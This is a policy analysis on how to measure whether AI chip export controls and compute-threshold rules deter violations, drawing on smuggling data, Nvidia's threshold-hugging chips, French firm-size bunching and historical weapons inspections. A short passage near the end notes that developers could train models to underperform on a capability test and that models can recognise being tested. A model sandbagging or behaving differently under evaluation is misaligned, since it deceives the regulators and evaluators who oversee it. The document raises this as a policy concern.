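The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it punishes to deter. When the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million in February 2026, the head of the agency spoke of "deterring wrongdoers". According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the penalty was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. In June the German company Bosch, which had reported itself and cooperated, agreed to pay $36 million, half the $72 million value of the sensors and software it had sold to Huawei. A company that discovers an offence has a strong reason to confess if it thinks BIS may find out anyway.

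Neither case concerned AI chips, and both took years to resolve. Applied Materials made its shipments in 2021 and 2022, and Bosch's began in 2020. A jump in penalties in 2026 may therefore reflect offences from years earlier. Evaluators should sort cases by the date of the offence, though offences from recent years will be undercounted until investigators have had time to find and resolve them.

As with seizures, twice as many cases can mean twice as much smuggling or twice the rate of detection. The count also depends on officials' decisions, and can fall when they drop a case even though the amount of smuggling stays the same. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are asking for records of a Singapore investigation involving Nvidia, while lawmakers examine whether officials mishandled it.

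Investigators could tell whether a rise in cases reflects more smuggling or better detection by tracing chips back to their original buyers. Suppose they trace 1,000 smuggled chips on sale in China and find that 100 came from sellers already named in a case. Officials then know of roughly 10% of the trade. Suppose cases double over the next year. If 200 of a new sample of 1,000 trace back to known sellers, detection has doubled and smuggling has probably stayed the same. If the figure is still 100, smuggling has doubled.

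The number of smuggled chips could be estimated the way biologists count fish, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The chips in known cases would serve as the marked fish, so the method works only if they are as likely to reach the open market as other smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, so most could turn up in a sample of chips on sale. It could not do the calculation because nobody knows how many of the chips that reporters saw on sale came from the schemes that prosecutors have described.

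Two other measures would help to tell the explanations apart.

| Measure | If smugglers are doing more | If officials are catching more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggled chips that trace back to a known case | No change | Rises |
| Violations per hundred randomly chosen audits | Rise | No change |
| Gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs figures | Widens | No change at first, then narrows if offenders are deterred |

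The November 2026 rule will test the last row. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule added licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries because the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. If the rule works, the Malaysian gap should shrink during 2027 without a similar gap opening elsewhere.

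The United Arab Emirates is a rough comparison for Malaysia. In July 2026 BIS allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. If smuggling responds mainly to how easy chips are to obtain, Emirati figures should start to look suspicious as Malaysian ones improve. But BIS loosened the rules for a country it trusted and tightened them for countries it didn't, so the two would probably have differed anyway. Comparing each country with its own past would remove part of that difference.

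The rule will also give BIS more information about the trade, so cases may rise in 2027 even if smuggling falls. Sellers who use the exemption for buyers with an American headquarters must report those sales, according to Morrison Foerster, and licence applications will provide more information about other sales.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

The most serious criticism of the controls is that they gave Huawei its home market. Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that over the past year Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the main source of AI computing power in China. It attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after Washington restricted the H20.

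A rising market share is weak evidence of faster progress. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 units of computing power from Nvidia and 30 from Huawei, which gives Huawei 23% of the market. If Washington then bans Nvidia's sales and Huawei's output rises to 40, Huawei has the whole market, but China gets less than a third of the computing power it had before. To tell whether the controls helped Huawei, we need to know whether its output would have risen from 30 to 40 without them.

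Huawei's actual output is growing fast from a low base. Epoch AI's report *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, when Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so the report puts 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the end of the range most favourable to Huawei.

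Huawei's AI chip sales are limited by supply. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor, and Chinese firms make little of it. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, also fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the Taiwanese company TSMC does for Nvidia, because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. Since Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, it does not sell more when a competitor leaves.

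Washington's ban on selling advanced chips therefore raises demand for Huawei's products, while its controls on memory and machinery limit what Huawei can make. Whether the controls have sped up Chinese self-sufficiency depends on the net effect of these two policies, and at present the limits on supply seem to outweigh the added demand.

Huawei's chips have also relied on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI thinks that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips expected this year depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. It expects that once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's output will stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. This forecast is useful because it can be proved wrong. If Huawei produces much more than 1% of Nvidia's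 output with Chinese memory, supporters of the controls have overrated the limits on supply.

Analysts disagree about even the basic figures. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. On Epoch AI's numbers, a hundredfold increase would take Huawei to almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output. The two must be using very different estimates of Huawei's output, although both put it far behind Nvidia.

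The critics have a better argument about the longer run. Nvidia's chips come with mature software that developers know well, while the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. When they can't, they have to make Huawei's chips work, and every project that does so improves the software and trains more engineers to use it. These gains will not show in production figures for years, so the current figures can't refute the criticism.

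Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. Huawei was developing AI chips before the controls, and after Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. Those restrictions are good evidence that China will now give up some computing power for independence, but poor evidence of what it would have done without the controls. Washington had just cut off the H20, and Beijing may have concluded that it couldn't rely on American chips.

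### What policy reversals can teach

When a government reverses a policy, researchers can compare the periods before, during and after it. The US government has reversed AI policies several times, most clearly on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20, and sales stopped. By July smugglers had brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch AI uses. If the earlier H20 sales were spread evenly over about a year, the ban cut China's supply by around $4.5 billion worth of chips a quarter, or 55,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips amounted to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. If all the smuggling was a response to the ban, it replaced only about a fifth of the lost spending but four-fifths of the lost computing power, because many of the smuggled chips were Blackwells,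 which are far more powerful than the H20.

That probably overestimates the response. Some of the chips would have come in anyway, and the supply of Blackwells was growing in the same months, so smuggling might have risen without a ban.

The United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, and black-market demand seemed to fall at first. China then restricted imports of the chip, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling recovered. Because the two policy changes came so close together, researchers can't separate the effect of renewed legal supply from the effect of China's restrictions.

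The approval of H200 sales to China was a larger change. President Trump announced it in December 2025, and BIS put it into effect the following month. The Council on Foreign Relations, which opposes the sales, says three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is roughly one H100-equivalent by processing speed, so three million would also exceed China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

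The approval should lead smugglers to concentrate on Blackwells, which are still barred. The US government takes 25% of the revenue from legal H200 sales, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, so the price rises by no more than a third even if Chinese buyers bear the whole charge. Epoch AI thinks that smuggled chips can cost 50% to 100% more than the manufacturer's price, so legal H200s should undercut smuggled ones. The number of smuggled chips could then fall while their total computing power stays the same or rises.

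To test this, researchers need to know how many H200s have arrived. Approving exports changes little if BIS grants few licences or Beijing discourages purchases, and in April Epoch AI still called the effect on legal shipments uncertain. Customs figures and Nvidia's sales by region would show whether the policy took effect. If it did, researchers could then check Huawei's orders, because critics of the controls predict that Chinese developers will drop Huawei's chips once they can buy Nvidia's.

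Washington can also reverse a policy before anyone can learn much from it. In 2026 a restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's AI models lasted about three weeks. That is long enough to see which customers switched to another company's model and how many came back, but far too short to see whether foreign developers would have built a replacement, since training a large model takes months and building a chip industry takes many years. Customers who believed the restriction would soon end also had little reason to change their plans.

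## Chips and models kept just below a legal threshold

Most acts that a rule deters leave no record, but a rule with a numerical threshold can leave some evidence of what it deterred. A company that would have gone slightly over the threshold may stop slightly under it, where outsiders can still count it. Economists call the resulting cluster bunching. They first used bunching to study taxes and have since applied it in many other fields, according to *Bunching* (Kleven 2016).

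### Counting the crowd

Suppose a safety law applies to data centres that use 10 megawatts or more. A researcher counts the country's data centres in bands one megawatt wide and finds 32 between 9 and 10. To estimate how many there would have been without the law, the researcher draws a smooth curve through the other bands, leaving out those near the threshold because the law may have affected their counts. If the curve gives 20 for the 9-to-10 band, the excess is 12, so about a dozen operators seem to have built smaller than they otherwise would have.

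If the expected number is 20, chance would produce 32 or more only about 0.8% of the time. If the curve should have given 25, that rises to 10%. So the result depends on how accurately the curve estimates the number there would have been without the threshold.

Two checks can help show whether the law caused the 12 extra data centres just below 10 megawatts. If companies built smaller to avoid the law, there should be a shortage of data centres just above that size. The cluster below the threshold should also be missing in years or countries without the law. If it exists because 9.5 megawatts is the size of a popular transformer, it will appear there too.

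Even if there is a real cluster of data centres just below the threshold, it isn't enough to tell us what the operators did. Some may have built smaller, and others may have built what they had planned and reported a lower figure, as auditors in Gujarat did when they recorded pollution readings just under the limit. The method also misses operators whose plans were far from the threshold. An operator who gave up a 50-megawatt project because of the law would not appear at 9 megawatts.

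### French firms with 49 workers

In France, many labour laws apply once a firm reaches 50 workers. The firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits under a formal plan and report its labour contracts to the government every month. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied how firms responded, using tax records of about 200,000 manufacturers from 1995 to 2007.

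Economists have an unusually good idea of how many firms to expect at each size, because in most countries the number of firms with n workers follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to n^(−β) for some fixed β. If β is 2, there should be (49/50)², or 96%, as many firms with 50 workers as with 49. In France the number drops sharply between 49 and 50 workers. A bulge of extra firms begins at about 46 workers, and just above 50 there are far fewer firms than the power law implies. The United States has no such bulge.

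Beyond the valley, the number of firms follows the power law again, but at a lower level. A one-off cost of reaching 50 workers would produce only the bulge and the valley. The lower level suggests that the duties also cost firms something for every worker they employ, so even firms well past the line stay smaller than they would have been. From the size of the drop, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, or €92,000 a year for a firm that pays 100 workers €40,000 each.

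"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The count of firms just below the threshold shows that the duties change what firms do. Converting that count into a share of GDP requires a model of wages and production, and the result depends heavily on the model. The estimate also leaves out whatever French workers gain from works councils and safety committees.

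Errors in recorded firm sizes can hide bunching just below a threshold. The tax forms give the average of four worker counts a year, while the labour laws use several slightly different counts, which is probably one reason the bulge starts at 46 rather than 49. With typical errors of about 15%, the break at 50 is still visible on a chart. Garicano and colleagues show that the break would be almost impossible to see if recorded sizes were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.65.

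### Nvidia's chips for China

Under BIS's first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if it exceeded a certain calculating speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the calculating-speed limit and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, an A100 with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similarly slowed H100, followed.

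In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on connections and tightened the limits on calculation. The new limits used total processing performance, the speed measure also used in the November 2026 rule, and performance density, which is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. With minor exceptions, a chip needed a licence if its performance was at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed three more chips for China.

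| Chip | Nearest limit | The chip's figure | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Connection of 600 gigabytes a second | 400 | 33% |
| H20 (2023) | Performance of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 (2023) | Density of 3.2 | 3.14 | 2% |
| L2 (2023) | Performance of 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |

The bunching here is clear without fitting a smooth curve. The H20 is a cut-down H100, which scores about 15,800, so Nvidia gave up 85% of the chip's calculating speed and stopped 1.3% short of the threshold. It is hard to think of a commercial reason to do that. It is also unusually clear what Nvidia would have done without the controls, because it was selling its best chips in China until they took effect. The redesigned chips are therefore strong evidence that the controls constrain legal sellers, since Nvidia wanted the Chinese market and still did not openly sell H100s there.

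Chips and models kept just below a legal threshold are much weaker evidence that a rule reduced harm than that it changed what companies built. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limits chip speed only as a means of holding back Chinese military and frontier AI. Nvidia's A800, which complied with the 2022 limits, calculated exactly as fast as the A100. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, point out that Chinese companies trained leading models, including Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the limits. Nvidia gave up more computing speed with the H20, but the 2023 rule did not limit memory, and the H20 had more and faster memory than the H100.

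Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, meaning that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Nvidia's redesigns, by contrast, were legal and public, so BIS learned from each one what its limits had left out. When it restricted the H20 in April 2025, its criteria included memory speed.

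### Models near the compute thresholds

Bunching is much harder to detect in training compute, where the thresholds are 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. Epoch AI's list of very large models, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 that were probably trained with at least 10^25 operations and mentions 22 more that might be over. The only two on the list above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, is the largest training run Epoch AI knows of.

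There are probably many more by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

No developer is known to have kept a model under either line to escape the rules. If anything, the list shows a cluster just over the EU's line, where avoidance would leave a gap. Of the 25 models for which it gives a figure, six lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. But developers trained all six before the EU's duties began in August 2025. One of them, Inflection-2.5, would be under the line at 8.4 × 10^24 by its developer's description. Epoch AI raised the estimate because the model outperformed an earlier one trained with 10^25.

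A researcher who repeated the exercise with newer models would still have very few to study. The 33 models come from just 12 developers. Suppose a smooth curve implies three models in the band just below the threshold and the researcher finds five. That excess is proportionally slightly larger than 32 data centres against an expected 20, but five or more models would appear by chance about 18% of the time.

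The estimates are also too rough. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and eight of the 33 models have no figure. For some others, Epoch AI estimated it from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, more than enough to hide the French bulge. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10^25, well over.

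Even exact figures would be hard to interpret, because developers have other reasons to use less training compute. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 had followed the earlier pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Someone looking for deterrence might suspect that OpenAI was avoiding regulators.

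Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a different explanation. Developers had found better methods of post-training, the further training that follows the main run. With these methods, a model given $20 million of main training and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one given about $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI was also in a hurry because competitors were ahead in coding. Epoch AI does not list legal thresholds among the reasons. But a tenfold saving in main training would move many models below a threshold, and a researcher who drew the curve from older models would mistake the saving for an effect of the law.

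Some of the computation has moved out of training. A developer can get more from a smaller model by letting it compute for longer on each question, and the thresholds don't count that computation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) calls this the clearest loophole in the existing rules. Reusing parts of an existing model or fine-tuning a smaller one can also keep a developer under a threshold. These methods save money, so using one is not a sign that a developer wanted to avoid the rules.

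The largest developers have little reason to stay under the threshold. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer that stopped at 10^25 for two years would have about a twenty-fifth of its rivals' compute. A risk assessment is a much smaller burden. Any bunching just below the threshold will probably come from smaller developers whose next model would barely cross it and for whom the paperwork is a larger share of the budget.

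### What a reporting threshold is meant to deter

When Nvidia kept its chips just below BIS's limit, BIS got at least part of what it wanted. The EU would not want a developer to stop at 9 × 10^24 operations, because its law is meant to make large training runs visible to regulators, not to prevent them. Developers clustering just under a reporting threshold would therefore be an unwanted effect of the law, like the French firms that chose not to grow, and the size of the cluster would show how many developers regulators are learning less about.

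Evaluators have to look for the benefit in what developers do after crossing the threshold. Under the EU AI Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will, though they may argue that their model does not pose a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. A simple test would be to compare the number of notifications with outside estimates of how many developers have crossed the threshold. If outside researchers think that 12 developers have models over it and nine have notified the Commission, then either three are not complying or the researchers' estimates are wrong, and the Commission can find out which.

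The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The number of providers that had their documents ready when the requests arrived would be good evidence of whether the prospect of enforcement had made them prepare.

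The same powers would let the AI Office test properly for bunching. Providers below the threshold don't have to notify anyone, so a count of notifications can't show whether models cluster just below it. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes that all providers of general-purpose models must document certain information and give it to the authorities. If the Office collected training compute from all of them, it could replace outsiders' guesses with developers' own figures. It would still have few models to count, and it would have to trust the figures or check a sample.

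Safety frameworks and signatures are easier to count but harder to attribute to the thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before the EU's duties or California's law applied to them. After the EU published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, most of the large American developers signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since signing is optional, a refusal is not a violation, and a signature may show only that a company already worked roughly as the code describes. A threshold's marginal effect is what it adds to these voluntary practices, so the developers to watch are those that had no framework before the law required one.

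A published framework may also contain very little. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, argues that developers still decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. Two developers could both publish frameworks and count as equally compliant even if one tested for a week and the other for three months. The paper proposes a public list of such choices where each developer would have to show what it decided. Outsiders could then check whether developers become more careful after crossing the legal threshold, which they can't learn by counting documents.

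### Whether compute is the right thing to measure

Some critics, including Gupta and Reddie, reject the assumption that a model's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. They point to the Ukrainian military, which uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training a system to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither the Ukrainian models nor a system trained on that dataset would come near a compute threshold, but a very large model that helps people write letters would exceed it.

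Gupta and Reddie also argue that because Washington never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, officials could move the thresholds whenever commercial priorities changed. When the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and later approved H200 sales, the debate was about competitiveness and the burden on industry, with little discussion of which misuse had become more or less likely. They would instead regulate systems based on demonstrated capabilities, using tests that experts keep updating.

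Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, concede that compute can be a poor guide to risk. Their defence of compute thresholds depends on what crossing one triggers. If the developer is barred from releasing the model, a bad measure does damage, and regulators should first weigh the costs and benefits carefully. If the developer only has to register the model, the worst result is that some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended, a burden Casper and his colleagues consider negligible beside the risks. They also think compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate AI systems well.

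The two sides are partly arguing about different rules. Gupta and Reddie write mostly about export controls, where a poor measure can block harmless sales and let dangerous systems through. Casper and colleagues defend registration, and with a dozen developers on Epoch AI's list, their point about paperwork is convincing for now. That point will weaken if the thresholds stay where they are, because Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by 2030, most of them presumably well behind the leaders.

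The argument also assumes that no one deliberately stays below the threshold. French manufacturers did so to avoid works councils and monthly reports. If AI developers did the same, a registration rule would collect less of the information that justifies it, especially about the developers who most wanted to avoid scrutiny.

Replacing compute thresholds with tests of ability would not remove the problem, because developers could also keep their models just below a test score. That might even be easier, since a developer could train a model to do badly on one particular test, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which other people can notice. Models can also come to recognise when someone is testing them, as Issues in Science and Technology reports. Constantly changing the tests, as Gupta and Reddie propose, would make it harder but not impossible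 to game them.

Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen and add checks on how developers and customers run a finished model. Using both would also help regulators detect avoidance. If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that performs as well as others trained with 5 × 10^25, it may have found a better method or understated its compute, and a regulator has good reason to ask which.

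## What potential violators say and write

Outsiders can count the chips and models that companies build, but they usually have to guess why companies made those choices. The people who made the decisions know the reasons, and some leave a record in memos, taped meetings, interviews or testimony. Only this kind of evidence can show directly that somebody planned an offence and dropped it out of fear, but it is easy to fake or misread.

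### Testing a claim with documents

Suppose a distributor in Singapore refused a large chip order in December 2026, and an investigator wants to know whether the managers feared prosecution. Political scientists call this kind of investigation process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies evidence by how much finding it, or failing to find it, would matter.

In a hoop test, the investigator looks for something that must be there if the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that managers refused an order because they feared prosecution under the new rule. They must then have known about the rule when they refused. If they first heard of it afterward, the claim is false. If they already knew, the claim could be true, but they may have refused because the buyer had bad credit. In a smoking-gun test, the investigator looks for something that would nearly settle the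 question, such as an email that reads "Turn this down, we could go to prison." Not finding one is only weak evidence against the claim, since frightened managers may prefer to say such things aloud.

Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, and a 2019 addendum recommends later work that uses Bayes' rule to treat them as matters of degree. The table applies the rule to made-up figures for an investigator who starts out 50% sure that fear was the reason.

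| Evidence | Chance of finding it if fear was the reason | Chance if it was not | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers knew of the rule beforehand | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| An email that mentions prison | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The 1% in the bottom row depends on why the managers wrote the email. If they expected BIS to read their files, they might have written it to look good, whatever their real reason. If that raises the 1% to 10%, finding the email makes the investigator only 67% sure. An investigator therefore has to ask who wrote a document, for whom, and what they hoped to gain.

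### Weapons that Iraq no longer had

Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its intelligence agencies believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. The record of UN inspections from 1991 to 1998 seemed to support them, because Iraqi officials had blocked the inspectors, lied to them and changed their story whenever caught.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of about 1,600 people, searched the sites, read captured files and questioned captured officials. According to *Regime Strategic Intent* and the other key findings of its 2004 report, Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and there was no credible sign that it had made more. It had also ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and its biological weapons programme around 1995. Saddam still meant to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended. The group concluded that Iraq had stopped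 producing chemical weapons because he wanted sanctions lifted or feared an attack if anyone found weapons.

The threats had therefore largely worked, though the governments making them thought they were failing. The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* documents this partly from recordings Saddam made of his own meetings. In August 1991 he told advisers, "I have given them everything," and complained that the Americans had given nothing in return. He may have been posing for the advisers, but he had no reason to expect Washington to hear the tape, so the recording is better evidence than a public speech.

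Historians disagree about why Iraq kept behaving as if it had something to hide. Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group's investigation in 2004, said that Saddam was deliberately ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran, according to RFE/RL. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support for this in the captured records. In them, officials fear that each new admission will bring more punishment, so they admit only what the inspectors already know. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how further admissions and further denials both made it less likely that sanctions would end.

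In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who knew the weapons programmes well, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials listed the secrets he could reveal and declared all of them. They also locked boxes of documents in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and tipped off the inspectors, so that he would get the blame. This fits the view that Iraq confessed whatever outsiders already knew. It doesn't rule out a bluff aimed at Iran, because Kamil was about to expose the bluff anyway. The CIA later concluded that the henhouse papers were a genuine attempt to disclose the programmes. At the time, though, the new admissions convinced Western analysts that Iraq was good at hiding things.

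The Survey Group had to be wary of its sources. Detainees expected to stand trial, and many blamed people who were dead or abroad. Duelfer says in *Finding the Truth* that tips about hidden weapons were often scams for reward money and that some of the most promising documents were forgeries. Saddam did have a reason to talk, because otherwise his lieutenants would shape his legacy. The group compared his account with theirs and with files not written for investigators, such as the oil ministry's sales records.

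The captured records also bear on why Iraq did not use the chemical and biological weapons it still had during the 1991 Gulf War. According to a summary of a talk at the Washington Institute, the most widely accepted explanation is that an American threat of nuclear retaliation deterred Saddam. The Survey Group found that just before the war he had authorised biological attacks, apparently only if his leadership was in danger or the Americans used unconventional weapons. If he always meant these weapons as a last resort, the nuclear threat may not have affected his decision.

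A company that has stopped breaking the rules can still look guilty, as Iraq did, because it is hiding past violations. If a distributor smuggled chips in 2024, stopped in 2026 for fear of prosecution and shredded the old records, inspectors in 2027 would find gaps in the files and evasive staff, as they would at a distributor that was still smuggling. A promise of leniency for past offences would help to tell them apart, because only the distributor that had stopped could confess without giving up its smuggling business. BIS went some way towards this when it halved Bosch's penalty.

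### Weapons that the Soviet Union denied

The Soviet Union did the reverse of Iraq, promising to give up biological weapons and then building more. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971. They signed the treaty banning such weapons when it opened for signature the following April. Britain's draft had included inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped them from the final text, so the Soviet leaders ran little risk of getting caught. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, seven or eight of which could start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

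Outsiders saw one major sign of this, an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and the US government blamed a leak from a weapons facility. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that an American professor living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had consulted, doubted the American explanation. In 1988 Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and showed photographs from the autopsies. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) called their account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks.

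The doctors' account was wrong. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time, and he cleared himself by blaming the army and the KGB, so his word alone would not have settled the matter. Meselson then took a team to the city and published the findings in 1994. Tissue slides from the victims showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes, and nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Infected meat could hardly have produced that pattern.

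The first insider to describe the whole Soviet biological weapons programme was the director of one of its laboratories, who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Even these papers may contain falsehoods, because Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied to the Politburo too. According to Zilinskas, many people outside the security world first heard of the programme in 1994, when a British newspaper named the defector.

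Governments can also plant false inside evidence. After the United States ended its biological weapons programme in November 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was secretly continuing. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that the trick did not influence the Soviet decision to break the treaty. That conclusion is fairly convincing, because blaming the trick would have given the officials an excuse.

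Iraq and the Soviet Union both denied having banned weapons, and after 1991 Iraq's denial was largely true. An AI developer's denial of an undeclared training run is equally poor evidence of whether the run took place.

### How likely people think they are to get caught

Insiders are also the only source on what violators believe about the risk of being caught, and that belief matters more than the actual risk. Tyler notes that the two often differ widely. The actual chance of punishment is often low, especially for minor offences, so the law relies on people overestimating it. But in one case Tyler cites, publicity about a crackdown reduced drunk driving only until drivers realised that few people were getting caught, and then it returned to its old level. Anyone who measures the effect of BIS's November rule in its first few months could overestimate how long the effect will last.

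Tyler ranks the speed of punishment between its certainty and its severity in importance. Speed is a weakness of export enforcement, where cases such as the one against Applied Materials take years.

Tyler also stresses that the effect of perceived risk is usually weak. In a 1993 study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk accounted for about 5% of the variation in drug use. That is more than it sounds, because if half of a group use drugs and half think the risk is high, 5% means that about 39% of those who think the risk is high use drugs, against 61% of the rest. Some of this link may come from drug use affecting perceived risk, since people who have used drugs for years without getting caught learn to think the risk is low.

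Another estimate in Tyler's review is that a risk of getting caught below about 30% has little or no deterrent effect. If so, Becker's model overstates how well small risks deter, and a real smuggler might ignore the 15% chance that deters the smuggler in the model. A large company with lawyers is less likely to ignore it, so the threshold may apply to small traders but not to cloud providers.

Tyler found that people obey rules more because they see the authorities as fair and entitled to obedience than because they expect punishment. An engineer who finishes a risk assessment because the law seems reasonable has not been deterred. Interviewers need to ask about both motives, or they will credit the penalty with compliance it did not cause.

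### What AI companies say about the rules

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the interview, explains that Liang's hedge fund pays for DeepSeek, which had no plans to raise money. So Liang was probably not making excuses to investors, but he may have been hoping for help from Beijing.

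Other Chinese executives said similar things at a Beijing summit in January 2026. Justin Lin, who leads Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Executives at the summit blamed limited computing power and American export controls. An analyst quoted in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) suggested they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips. The timing supports this, because Beijing had reportedly urged some companies to pause purchases of Nvidia's H200, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

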